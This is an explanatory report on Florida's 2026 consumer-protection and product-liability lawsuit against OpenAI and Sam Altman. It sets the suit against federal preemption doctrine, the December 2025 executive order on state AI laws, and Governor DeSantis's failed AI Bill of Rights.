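# Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI and the federal effort to limit state AI regulation

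## The parties, the sequence of events and what preemption means

On 1 June 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Uthmeier alleges that the company deceived Floridians about ChatGPT's safety and released a dangerous product, and he relies entirely on Florida law. Six months earlier, on 11 December 2025, President Donald Trump had signed an executive order meant to curb state regulation of artificial intelligence (AI).

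Both events bear on the unsettled question of how much authority over AI companies belongs to the states and how much to the federal government. Much of the answer depends on preemption, the rule that valid federal law displaces state law that Congress has overridden or that conflicts with federal law.

### The parties

The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026), which opened the case, names the Department of Legal Affairs as the only plaintiff. Attorney General James Uthmeier heads the department. Florida's voters elect the attorney general separately from the governor. Governor Ron DeSantis is Uthmeier's ally but is not a party to the suit.

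Uthmeier, a Republican lawyer, was DeSantis's chief of staff from October 2021 until February 2025, when DeSantis appointed him attorney general to replace Ashley Moody, who had left for the US Senate. Uthmeier won election to the office on 3 November 2026, as Soule (2026) reported in *Republican James Uthmeier wins Florida attorney general's race*. The margin was about 51 per cent to 49. DeSantis leaves office in January 2027, and Byron Donalds succeeds him. The change of governor does not interrupt the suit because it belongs to the attorney general's office, though a defeat for Uthmeier might have interrupted it.

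The defendants are Altman and five companies in the OpenAI group. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, added an arm that capped investors' profits in 2019, and removed the caps in a restructuring completed in October 2025. According to the office, the nonprofit (now the OpenAI Foundation) governs the group, while OpenAI Group PBC, a for-profit company, builds and markets ChatGPT. The remaining three companies run the subscription business, own the technology or hold shares in the others. All five are headquartered in San Francisco. The office wants to hold Altman personally liable, alleging that he directed ChatGPT's design, safety policies and release. It says ChatGPT has millions of users in Florida, including tens of thousands under 13.

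In a policy agenda published two days after the suit, OpenAI (2026) says its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The attorney general's office quotes similar statements against the company as part of the safety marketing it calls deceptive.

The Trump administration is not a party either. Its role comes from the December 2025 order, which created an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also put conditions on some federal grants. Pam Bondi, who was Florida's attorney general from 2011 to 2019, led the Justice Department when Trump signed the order. Todd Blanche succeeded her in April 2026.

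Trump, DeSantis and Uthmeier are all Republicans, so the dispute does not follow party lines. The Axios report *States defiant in face of Trump's AI executive order* described Republican governors who went ahead with their own AI plans after the order. DeSantis had already objected to the idea of Congress blocking state regulation without a "coherent regulatory scheme" to replace it. The Axios report also quoted Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator in California, who promised to challenge the administration in court if it tried to enforce the order.

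### The sequence of events

- 4 December 2025: DeSantis proposed an "AI Bill of Rights" for Florida. According to Axios, the plan included parental controls, data privacy, limits on the use of a person's name and image without consent, and protection against harms from data centres.
- 11 December 2025: Trump signed the December 2025 order.
- 9 April 2026: Uthmeier announced an investigation of OpenAI in a post on X. Fabbro (2026), in *Florida AG Says Launched An Investigation Into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, quoted his accusation that the company's activities had "facilitated the recent FSU mass shooting". He meant an attack at Florida State University in April 2025, in which a gunman killed two people.
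- 21 April 2026: Uthmeier announced a criminal investigation as well, after state prosecutors had read the gunman's conversations with ChatGPT. The announcement is in the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026). This inquiry is separate from the civil suit.
- 1 June 2026: The office filed the civil suit in the state circuit court for Highlands County, in central Florida. Uthmeier called it the "first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit" against OpenAI, as the Associated Press reported in *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman, claiming company hid ChatGPT risks* (2026).
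- Summer 2026: OpenAI transferred the case to the federal court in Fort Pierce, a step that lawyers call removal. Its ground, as WQCS reported in *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026), was that the complaint refers to the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), a federal statute on data collected from children under 13. On 10 July the state asked the judge to send the case back.
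- September 2026: The federal judge did so, an act that lawyers call remand. The legal publisher Mealey's reported the decision on 10 September in *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026).
- 28 September 2026: Uthmeier asked the Highlands County court for a temporary injunction, an order that would restrain OpenAI while the case is still undecided. Walker and Lotz (2026), in *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*, reported the request and OpenAI's reply.

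The injunction request is the latest recorded step in the case. *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026), an entry in Digital Policy Alert's online tracker of technology regulation, still listed the request as undecided in mid-November, and news outlets had reported no ruling by early December. The only significant ruling so far therefore concerns which court hears the case, and no judge has decided whether OpenAI broke Florida law.

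### What preemption means

The rule comes from the Supremacy Clause in Article VI of the US Constitution. The clause makes the Constitution, the statutes Congress passes under it, and treaties "the supreme Law of the Land", which judges in every state must follow. When a state law conflicts with valid federal law, the federal law prevails. Both state and federal judges apply this rule, so a company can invoke it in either court system.

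*Express preemption* occurs when Congress writes into a statute that states may not regulate some matter. In 1978, for example, Congress barred the states from enforcing laws related to airlines' prices, routes or services. Florida therefore cannot cap the fare that a national airline charges, even for a flight from Miami to Tallahassee. Disputes over express preemption are mostly about wording, such as how much "related to" covers. Congress often adds a savings clause, which lists the state laws that remain in force, and courts must then also decide what that list covers.

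*Conflict preemption* needs no such wording. It applies when nobody could obey both the federal and the state law, or when the state law would obstruct Congress's goals. For example, federal law requires a generic drug's label to match the brand-name label. Patients who had suffered side effects sued generic manufacturers under state law for failing to print stronger warnings. In *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), the Supreme Court rejected the claims because the manufacturers could not have changed the labels on their own without breaking federal law.

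*Field preemption* applies when federal regulation of a subject is so thorough that states cannot add their own rules, even ones that don't conflict with federal law. The city of Burbank, California, banned jets from taking off from its airport between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m. The Supreme Court struck down the ban in 1973 because the federal government already regulated aircraft noise so extensively.

Express, conflict and field preemption are all forms of ordinary preemption, a defence in which the defendant argues that federal law overrides a particular state claim or remedy. The state or federal court hearing the case decides whether it does.

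*Complete preemption* is much rarer, and it also determines where a case may be heard. For example, an employee might sue an employer's health plan in state court for breach of contract because it refused to pay for an operation. A 1974 federal statute on employee benefits governs that subject so fully that courts treat the claim as federal, even if the employee brought it under state law, and the plan can move the case to federal court. The Supreme Court has recognised complete preemption under only a few statutes.

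The difference matters in Florida's case. Mealey's reported that the federal judge found complete preemption did not apply, which was one reason the case went back to Highlands County. OpenAI can still raise ordinary preemption there.

In domestic matters such as consumer protection, only the Constitution, Congress, or a federal agency using authority Congress gave it can preempt, or displace, state law.

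The Constitution can invalidate a state law even without a federal statute. Under the dormant Commerce Clause, a doctrine judges derived from Congress's power over interstate trade, states may not discriminate against interstate commerce or unduly burden it. For instance, a state cannot let its own wineries ship bottles to customers' homes while forbidding out-of-state wineries to do so. Lawyers usually treat this doctrine as separate from preemption, although both can invalidate state laws.

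A federal agency's rule can preempt state law if a statute supports it. When the federal Department of Transportation phased in new car restraints in the 1980s, it let car makers choose among airbags, automatic seat belts and other options. An injured driver later argued that Honda had been negligent because her 1987 car had no airbag. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court held that the federal rule blocked her claim because a duty to install airbags would have removed the choice the department had deliberately given car makers.

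A president's order is an instruction to the executive branch, and it can displace state law only if a statute or the Constitution gives the president power to do that. President George W. Bush once directed state courts to give effect to a judgment of the International Court of Justice. Texas refused, and in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) the Supreme Court sided with Texas. Axios said of the December 2025 order that preempting state regulation is a job for Congress, not the White House. Congress has passed no comprehensive statute on AI, so the administration has to work indirectly, by asking courts to strike down state laws on existing grounds, attaching conditions to federal money, or persuading Congress to legislate.

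### General law and AI-specific law

A state can control what AI companies do by passing an AI-specific law, meaning a statute that regulates AI systems or their developers as such. In 2025 California passed SB 53, Wiener's bill, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks. DeSantis's AI Bill of Rights would also have been an AI-specific law, but Florida's legislature did not enact it.

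A state can also enforce a general law, one that applies to all businesses, against an AI company. The main general law in this case is the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act (FDUTPA), the state's consumer-protection statute, which dates from 1973. A car dealer who winds back an odometer can violate it, and so can a gym that hides its cancellation fees. Uthmeier argues that a chatbot maker can also violate it by advertising a product as safe and reliable while knowing that it isn't.

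Florida sued OpenAI under general state law, not a law specific to AI. The Florida Attorney General's Office wrote in the complaint that it was suing "exclusively under the laws of the State of Florida", and it disclaimed any federal claim. The Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act (FDUTPA) accounts for only part of the case. Bloomberg Law reported in *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026) that the suit has ten claims, including product liability and negligence. Both are old branches of injury law that apply equally to ordinary products such as ladders.

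The choice affects what the state has to prove. Under an AI-specific law, a legislature sets a duty in advance for every developer the law covers, and a developer may violate it merely by lacking a required document. Under general law, the attorney general has to persuade a court that one company's past conduct was deceptive, unfair or careless. He needs no new legislation, but he has more to prove, and a judgment binds only the defendants. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told Walker and Lotz that the company wanted to work with Florida and other states on policies that "apply to the entire AI industry — not just one company".

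The choice also affects how exposed the state is to federal action. The December 2025 order targets state AI laws, and a 1973 consumer statute is not an obvious example of one. That gives Uthmeier some protection, but Congress could still preempt general laws if it worded an AI statute as broadly as the 1978 airline statute. In the late 1980s, several state attorneys general tried to use their ordinary consumer-protection laws against misleading fare advertisements. In *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992), the Supreme Court held that the airline statute blocked them because its wording was broad enough to cover general laws as well as laws written for airlines.

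Courts can also issue very specific orders under general law. Stan (2026) reported in *Stop calling it safe* that the injunction Uthmeier requested in September would stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails and would keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT. The request also covers the chatbot's use of first-person language and the ways it prolongs conversations. If the court granted the full request, OpenAI would have to follow detailed rules on how it builds and designs AI, even though Florida's legislature had never voted on them.

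## The executive order of December 2025 and what it can do to a state

The December 2025 order directs federal officials to use their existing powers against state AI laws, but does not itself cancel any of those laws. It tells officials to sue states, list the laws they consider onerous, withhold some grants, consider federal standards and draft a statute for Congress. A state therefore loses something only when one of those officials acts, and usually only if a court or Congress agrees.

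*Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), as published in the Federal Register, gives three reasons for intervening: fifty sets of rules make compliance harder, particularly for start-ups; some state laws force companies to build ideological bias into their models; and some regulate conduct beyond the state's borders. Its stated policy is to strengthen American dominance in AI "through a minimally burdensome national policy framework".

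### Which state laws the order covers

Most of the order applies to "State AI laws", which it does not define. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) noted that the order singles out only one, a Colorado law against discrimination by AI systems in areas such as hiring and lending. That law is specific to AI, and the section on grants refers to states "enacting an AI law", which also suggests a statute written for the technology, unlike FDUTPA.

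Two sections use wider language. The one addressed to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) refers to "conflicting State laws", and the one addressed to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) refers to state laws that require changes to an AI model's truthful outputs. This language could cover general laws that contain no reference to AI. For example, a state might use an ordinary civil-rights statute to make a bank change a model that screens loan applicants.

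The order's exemption for child safety applies only to the White House's legislative proposal to Congress, which must not seek to preempt otherwise lawful state AI laws on the subject. The same exemption covers state laws on data centres (apart from general permitting reforms), states' own purchase and use of AI, and other topics to be chosen later. The order's sections on lawsuits, grants and the list of onerous laws contain no such exemption, so the Justice Department could sue over a state's child-safety law for chatbots without departing from the order.

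The White House has given a broader assurance that it would not target state laws that seek to prevent fraud or protect consumers and children, according to an Associated Press story that Fortune (2026) carried in June. That assurance covers much of what Uthmeier is doing, but it is a statement of policy that the administration can change.

The order also says it creates no right that anyone can enforce against the federal government. OpenAI could not use it to compel the Justice Department to sue Florida, and Florida could not use it to hold the White House to the child-safety exemption.

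### Lawsuits by the Justice Department

The order gave the attorney general 30 days to create the AI Litigation Task Force, and Bondi did so on 9 January 2026. Under her memorandum, the Justice Department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), the attorney general or a designee chairs the task force, and its members come from the Civil Division, the Solicitor General's office and the department's senior leadership. The task force's "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the order's policy.

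The order suggests that the Task Force could argue that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce (the dormant Commerce Clause), that existing federal regulations preempt it, or that it is unlawful for some other reason. Preemption is hard to argue because there is so little federal law on AI. In *Arizona v. United States* (2012), the Justice Department persuaded the Supreme Court to strike down three parts of an Arizona immigration law, but Congress had already passed detailed immigration statutes, and it has passed nothing comparable on AI.

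JD Supra's *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* notes that creating the Task Force did not displace any state law or change what AI companies must do. The department still has to bring a case and win a court order, which can take a long time.

The department's first target was Colorado. On 9 April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, asked a federal court to block Colorado's law before it took effect on 30 June. The department joined the case later that month. The law firm Proskauer described this as apparently the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law since Trump signed the order.

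The Justice Department argued that the law violated the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection. According to its announcement, the law required companies to prevent unintentional "disparate impact", meaning worse results for one race or sex. If a hiring model recommended fewer women than men, for example, the developer might have to take sex into account when adjusting it, which the department regards as discrimination in itself. The department also objected that the law exempted some discrimination meant to increase diversity.

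This argument would be of little use against Florida. Uthmeier's claims concern deceptive marketing and a dangerous product, and they don't require OpenAI to treat people differently by race or sex.

In August the department also supported xAI against Minnesota. *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a federal judge was then considering whether to block the state's ban on AI tools that "nudify" people by turning ordinary photographs into fake nude images. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) identified the department's filing as a statement of interest, which lets the government give its view in a case without becoming a party.

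The Minnesota filing suggests that the department will oppose even a state law meant to protect people from abuse. But both cases involved AI-specific laws, and in both, a company had sued first.

### The Commerce Department's list of onerous laws

The order gave the Secretary of Commerce until 11 March 2026 to publish an evaluation of state AI laws. The evaluation had to identify laws that conflict with the order's policy and laws that the Task Force should challenge. At a minimum, it had to cover laws that require AI models to alter truthful outputs and laws that force companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment.

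The department needs little legal authority to publish its opinion of a state law, and the opinion has no legal force. But other parts of the order depend on the list. A state can lose broadband money if one of its laws is listed, and publishing the list starts the FCC's deadline. The Task Force does not have to wait for the list, though, because the order also lets it challenge laws that are not on it.

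The prospect of the list affected state politics before the deadline. Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026) reported in early March that Republican legislators in several states wanted to pass AI safety bills but feared angering the White House. The administration's message was that states should pass almost no AI laws until Congress acted.

That kind of pressure works best on a legislature, where a bill needs many votes and a few nervous members can stop it. An attorney general can sue under an existing statute without a legislative vote.

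### Broadband money and other grants

The order's main financial threat concerns the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment (BEAD) programme. Congress created the programme in 2021, with about $42 billion in funding, to bring high-speed internet to homes and businesses that lacked it. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, distributes the money to the states.

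The Trump administration changed the programme to favour the cheapest technology over fibre-optic cable. Roll Call's *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants* (2026) reported that about $21 billion remained after the states' first round of proposals. States hope to spend much of it on purposes other than building networks, such as teaching digital skills or helping people afford devices. Officials call funding for these purposes non-deployment money, and the order requires NTIA to declare states with onerous AI laws ineligible for it "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law".

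Florida has a lot of money at stake. NTIA's *BEAD Final Proposal Florida Overview* (2026) gives the state's allocation as $1.17 billion, of which it planned to spend $229.7 million on building networks. As of January, that left $940.3 million, about four-fifths of the total, though some of it may still go to construction.

NTIA has repeatedly postponed its decision on the remaining money:

- In March the agency delayed guidance on how states could spend it and which states might be ineligible. Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026) reported that officials wanted more time to review comments and hear from the states.
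- In June its head, Arielle Roth, told a House subcommittee that the guidance would come "this summer". Stateside's *Broadband Funding Advances, Digital Equity Returns* still found it unclear how the Commerce Department would enforce the condition on AI laws.
- On 3 September NTIA announced a new round of construction grants for locations that earlier rounds had missed, and left other uses to later guidance. Neenan (2026), in *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*, reported mixed feelings among state officials.
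- On 30 September senators of both parties were still pressing the agency to release the guidance, according to Keith (2026), in *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*.
- In early November the states received lists of locations that might qualify for the new construction round. Neenan (2026), in *States Receive BEAD Cleanup Round Locations*, described a process that would take nine months.

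At the end of September, all states were waiting for the non-deployment guidance, whether or not they had AI laws. The order's mandatory exclusion applies only to non-deployment money, so it does not require NTIA to exclude a state from the new construction round.

A state that lost money could argue that the administration had no authority to add the condition. Congress may attach conditions to grants, but it must state them clearly enough for a state to know what it is accepting. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld a statute that withheld 5 per cent of certain highway funds from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol. But Congress wrote no condition about AI laws into the 2021 broadband programme, and the order's phrase about what federal law allows suggests that the administration's authority may be limited.

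The threat has nevertheless been effective. MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws* reported that Tennessee legislators gutted a bill on the most advanced AI models after the White House intervened. In Missouri, opponents of a broad AI liability bill warned that passing it could cost the state $900 million in broadband money. MultiState also found that the administration let states proceed with child-protection rules for companion chatbots, so in practice it has applied the child-safety exemption beyond the one section that contains it.

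The order also directs every federal agency to consider whether it can deny other discretionary grants to states with conflicting AI laws, or require such states to promise not to enforce those laws while they receive the money. Each agency would need authority under the statute governing its grant programme. If an agency treated FDUTPA as an AI law, it might ask Florida to suspend the OpenAI suit in exchange for a grant, but the order's wording gives little support for that reading.

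### The tasks given to the FCC and the FTC

The order directs the chairman of the FCC, which regulates broadcasting and communications networks, to open a proceeding on a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models. The standard would preempt conflicting state laws, probably including California's SB 53, which requires developers to publish safety frameworks. The FCC must begin within 90 days after the Commerce Department publishes its list.

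Congress gave the FCC power over communications by wire and radio, which may not cover chatbots. The agency has already lost a similar dispute. In 2018 it repealed its rules requiring internet providers to treat all traffic equally and tried to stop states from adopting their own. A federal appeals court rejected the blanket ban in *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019) because the agency lacked the authority to impose it.

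The FTC enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, the federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. The order gave the agency 90 days to explain when that ban preempts state laws that require AI models to alter truthful outputs. After a 2–0 vote, the FTC published a proposal in July 2026, about four months late, and took comments until 31 July.

The FTC reasoned that users expect an AI system to give the most accurate answer it can, so a company that secretly steers the answers toward some other goal deceives them. In the FTC's view, a state law cannot excuse that deception. If a state law requires it, the company cannot obey both state and federal law, and the FTC argued that federal law overrides the state law by implication wherever the two conflict. It named Colorado's law as an example.

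According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), the FTC accepts that a company can avoid deceiving people by telling them clearly what its model is designed to do. A developer in Colorado could perhaps obey both state and federal law by telling users that it adjusts the model to comply with discrimination law. The FTC could reply that such disclosures are hard to make properly and that Colorado's law therefore obstructs the purpose of the federal one. Colorado has since revised its law, but the FTC says the new version raises similar concerns.

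The digital-rights group EFF (2026) asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal. It argued that the agency cannot preempt state AI laws that Congress has not displaced, and that a federal agency would violate the First Amendment by judging the accuracy of AI outputs.

A policy statement is also a weak basis for preempting state law. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), a musician who had lost her arm after an injection of a nausea drug sued the drug's maker over its warning label. The Food and Drug Administration had stated that its labelling rules preempted such suits. The Supreme Court gave that statement no weight and let her keep her award. A judge could treat an FTC statement about Colorado the same way.

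The FTC's proposal poses little danger to Florida's suit and may help it. According to Arnold & Porter, the agency would not treat a chatbot's unintended errors as deception, but a company that misrepresents how often they occur could violate Section 5. Uthmeier makes a similar argument about OpenAI's advertising.

### The recommendations of March 2026

On 20 March 2026 the White House published the proposal to Congress that the order had called for. It covers seven areas, including child protection, free speech, the workforce and preemption. ZwillGen's *White House AI Policy Framework* (2026) describes it as brief and notes that it creates no legal obligations. Congress would have to enact it before it could displace any state law.

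On preemption, the White House asks Congress to override state AI laws that impose undue burdens, while preserving some state powers. Four of its positions matter for Florida:

- *General law.* States should keep their traditional power to enforce general laws against AI developers and users, including laws that protect children, prevent fraud and protect consumers.
- *Children.* Congress should set safety requirements for AI services that minors are likely to use. It should also let states enforce their own general laws protecting children, such as bans on child sexual abuse material, when someone makes the material with AI.
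- *AI development.* States should not regulate the development of AI, because it crosses state lines and affects foreign policy and national security.
- *Third parties.* States should not penalise a developer because someone else used its model to break the law.

The recommendations' position on children is narrower in one respect than the order's exemption. The order protects state AI laws on child safety, whereas the recommendations explicitly preserve general laws that protect children. A child-safety statute written specifically for chatbots would therefore have a clearer exemption under the order. The difference does not hurt Florida's suit, which relies on general law.

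*White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Crossan, Franco and Serafino, 2026) also highlights a warning against vague standards and open-ended liability. This warning is in tension with the support for general law, because general laws are often vague. FDUTPA bans "unfair" practices without listing them all, and negligence depends on what a reasonable company would have done.

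Technology companies and venture capitalists praised the proposal. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Irks State Lawmakers Fearing Weaker Rules* (2026) reported that legislators in states with leading AI laws objected to losing their rules on safety and discrimination.

### How Florida's suit compares with federal policy

The deceptive marketing claims fit federal policy well because they rest on general law, which the recommendations would preserve and the order does not clearly cover. A company that lies about its product gains little by arguing that fifty states have different rules, since all of them forbid deceptive advertising.

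The claims about children also fit, since both documents allow state child protection and the White House itself wants AI services to protect minors. Florida's request to keep minors in the state off ChatGPT goes further than the safety features the White House proposes, but the difference is one of degree.

The injury claims are harder to reconcile with the recommendations. The White House does not want states to punish AI developers when a third party breaks the law. That objection does not apply when a chatbot's replies harm the user who reads them, but it does apply to an event such as the shooting at Florida State University, which Uthmeier has said OpenAI's activities facilitated. Florida can answer that it is holding OpenAI responsible for its own conduct, including how it designed ChatGPT and the warnings it failed to give. That answer may be harder to sustain in the separate criminal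 investigation, which began with the gunman's conversations with ChatGPT.

The sharpest conflict is over Florida's September request to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. OpenAI develops its models in California for users everywhere, so a county court in Florida would be setting conditions on a product for the whole country. The White House wants Congress to forbid this kind of state control over AI development, but it also wants states to keep enforcing general law, which Florida is relying on here. Congress would have to choose between these two positions.

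Other parts of the request are less of a problem. Limits on ChatGPT's first-person language would change how it addresses users but would not make it give false answers, which is what the order and the FTC object to. Florida could argue that ChatGPT is less likely to mislead people if it sounds less like a person.

None of these conflicts gives OpenAI a defence by itself, since neither the order's policy nor a recommendation to Congress can override FDUTPA. The order also provides few ways to punish Florida for suing. The Task Force's job is to challenge AI laws, and Florida's legislature never enacted DeSantis's AI Bill of Rights. The Commerce Department could withhold the state's broadband money because of the suit only if it listed FDUTPA, a 1973 consumer statute, as an onerous AI law.

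### The federal response

The Justice Department is not a party to Florida's case, and the recorded actions in it have been by the state and OpenAI. The department could support OpenAI by filing a statement of interest, as it did for xAI in Minnesota. A federal statute allows it to do this in both state and federal courts. The judge in Highlands County would consider its arguments but would not have to accept them.

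Such a filing would be awkward for the White House because Uthmeier could quote its own assurance about fraud, consumer and child-protection laws back to the department. Fortune published that assurance two weeks after he sued. The administration could more easily oppose the request to restrict new models, since it could do so without opposing the consumer-protection claims.

Trump's public statements about AI became less dismissive of the risks in autumn 2026. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. On 4 October he announced the Super Intelligence Force, a government task force on advanced AI. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters.

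The Justice Department then created a second AI task force. Dille (2026), in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*, reported that it would coordinate the department's criminal and civil enforcement involving AI and be the department's main link to the Super Intelligence Force. Unlike the AI Litigation Task Force, which was created to challenge state laws, the new group deals with misuse of AI, a concern closer to Uthmeier's own.

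On 19 November Trump told foreign leaders that the "bad elements" of AI needed careful management, but Bloomberg also quoted him as saying "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

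## DeSantis's AI bill and his argument for state authority

A week before Trump signed the December 2025 order, Governor DeSantis proposed a state AI law for Florida. The state Senate passed it twice in 2026, but the state House never voted on it. About a month after the second attempt failed, Uthmeier sued OpenAI under an existing statute.

### What the bill contained

DeSantis announced two proposals on 4 December 2025, which the law firm Greenberg Traurig described in *Florida Gov. Ron DeSantis Announces Proposed Citizens Bill of Rights* (2025). One would have let local governments refuse very large data centres. The other was the AI Bill of Rights, which Senator Tom Leek filed as Senate Bill 482 (SB 482) on 22 December. Representative Alex Rizo filed a House version, HB 1395.

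The text published by the Florida Senate (2026) includes a list of rights. Parents may "supervise, access, limit, and control" their children's use of AI, for example, and residents may know whether they are communicating with a person or a machine. The bill also set more specific rules:

- *Companion chatbots.* A minor would need a parent's consent to hold an account. Caputo (2026), in *DeSantis' AI Bill of Rights clears Senate*, describes these products as systems that mimic emotional connection. The bill exempted software used mainly by businesses, theme parks and schools' teaching tools.
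- *Disclosure.* A chatbot would have to tell users that it was not human, and repeat the message every hour.
- *Schools.* Parents could opt their children out of AI tools, and elementary schools could offer AI only in limited circumstances, such as under staff supervision.
- *Personal data.* The bill restricted what companies could do with users' information, which its sponsor in the special session said should not be "carelessly sold or exposed".
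- *Name and likeness.* A car dealer, for instance, could not put an AI-generated copy of a local athlete in an advertisement without her consent.
- *Chinese AI.* Public bodies could not sign or renew AI contracts with companies tied to certain foreign countries, including China.

The attorney general would have enforced the consumer rules. Caputo reported that companies would have had 45 days to correct a violation before facing fines of $50,000, unless the attorney general considered the violation too serious to wait. A platform that recklessly gave a minor access without consent could also have owed that minor up to $10,000. Uthmeier's department asked for $987,062 to hire four lawyers and two financial investigators for the work, according to The Capitolist, a Florida political news site.

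None of these rules governed the development of new AI models, which Uthmeier later asked a court to restrict.

### How the bill failed

SB 482 passed its two Senate committees by 10–0 and 18–0, and the full Senate by 35–2 on 4 March 2026. It died in the House on 13 March without a vote, according to the Florida Senate's official history, *CS/SB 482* (2026). Rizo's version died in a House subcommittee the same day.

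House Speaker Daniel Perez, a Miami Republican, had refused to bring the bill up. He told reporters that the federal government had "first dibs" on AI and that he doubted a state's ability to regulate technology. He also said that the House and the White House were "on the same page". In a later television interview, reported by WLRN (2026), he argued that Trump's order did not invite states to produce "50 different proposals".

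DeSantis tried again by putting AI on the agenda of a special session in late April. Days before it began, he cited the shooting at Florida State University and said voters would ask House members, "Why are you siding with big tech against the people of this state?" Route Fifty reported the remarks in *DeSantis pressures House to pass AI Bill of Rights, references FSU shooting* (2026).

Senator Jason Brodeur refiled the bill as SB 2-D. The Senate passed it 37–1 on 28 April, and it died in a House subcommittee the next day, according to the Florida Senate's *SB 2-D* (2026). Perez said the House would not consider AI because nobody had filed a bill before the session started. He presumably meant a House bill, since Brodeur had filed his on 24 April. DeSantis complained that no Republican in the House had bothered to file one, as Mitchell (2026) reported in *Florida Speaker Kills DeSantis AI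 Safeguards Bill*.

In February, The Daily Signal's *White House Takes Stand Against DeSantis AI Bill* (2026) cited unnamed sources who said that the White House had contacted Perez and his staff about opposing the bill. A White House official replied that the administration supported AI regulation that protected minors and called any reporting to the contrary "fatally flawed". The official did not say that the administration supported Florida's bill.

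It is unclear whether the bill would have passed if the White House had not contacted Perez. A source close to the House leadership told The Daily Signal that he had opposed it before he heard from the White House. He had also feuded with DeSantis, and the two chambers were fighting over the budget. But the White House's position made it harder for other House Republicans to challenge Perez.

The AI industry also supported Perez. Leading the Future, a political committee backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, endorsed him the week before the Senate's second vote. He had publicly stated his original position two months earlier, so the endorsement cannot explain it. After the bill died, the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, a free-market group, praised him in *Profile in Courage* (2026), which called the bill "troublingly broad and vague".

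### DeSantis's constitutional argument

DeSantis set out his argument at Florida Atlantic University on 15 December 2025, four days after Trump signed the order. The first two of its four steps are much stronger than the last two.

An executive order cannot bind the states, as *Medellín v. Texas* shows. In remarks published by Orlando Weekly, DeSantis was careful to say that the order "doesn't apply against the states directly". It can still affect them indirectly through lawsuits and conditions on grants.

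**Congress can preempt state law by statute.** Fox Business quoted DeSantis in *DeSantis says Florida can regulate AI despite Trump's executive order* as saying that Congress could do so under its Article I powers. He is correct, because Article I lets Congress regulate interstate commerce, which includes a chatbot sold across the country from San Francisco. But this limits his argument, because Congress could override a Florida AI law. His objection to Congress doing so is mainly about policy.

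DeSantis was only partly right that Florida's bill was consistent with the order, which he said encouraged much of what the state was doing, particularly on child safety. The order's exemptions for child safety and state purchasing covered some of the bill, but they did not clearly cover its rules on adults' likenesses or on disclosure to adult users. The exemptions also applied only to the White House's proposal to Congress. The administration's contact with Perez suggests that it did not share DeSantis's reading.

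DeSantis did not expect the Justice Department to sue Florida, but The Capitolist's *Florida can regulate AI despite Trump's order, DeSantis says* quoted him as saying that the state would be "well-positioned" to defeat a lawsuit based on the dormant Commerce Clause. Nobody could test either prediction because the bill never became law.

The prediction about the Commerce Clause was reasonable. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, even though most of the affected farms were in other states. Like California's ban, SB 482 set the same rules for companies inside and outside the state. A company could still have argued that the cost of complying was excessive for the benefit to Floridians.

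DeSantis also relied on the Tenth Amendment, which leaves to the states the powers that the Constitution neither gives to the federal government nor denies to the states. The amendment adds little to his argument, because a court would still have to decide whether the Commerce Clause denied Florida the power to pass this law.

DeSantis said less about free speech, which might have been a bigger problem for the bill. Technology companies had already used the First Amendment to challenge a 2024 Florida law that restricts children's social media accounts and requires parental consent for some teenagers. A federal judge blocked that law in June 2025, but in November an appeals court let Florida enforce it while the case continued. The AI bill's consent rule would probably have drawn a similar challenge.

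The first two steps apply to Uthmeier's lawsuit as well.

### How the lawsuit resembles the bill

The suit seeks some of what the House refused to pass. *Florida is now OpenAI's biggest problem in red America* (Atterbury and Leonard, 2026), a POLITICO article published the day after Uthmeier sued, said the suit "parallels the stalled legislation" by seeking parental consent before OpenAI collects data from some of its youngest users. The injunction request in September added more similarities.

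| Subject | The bill | The lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| Children | Minors need a parent's consent for a companion-chatbot account | OpenAI needs parental consent to collect some children's data; the September request would keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT |
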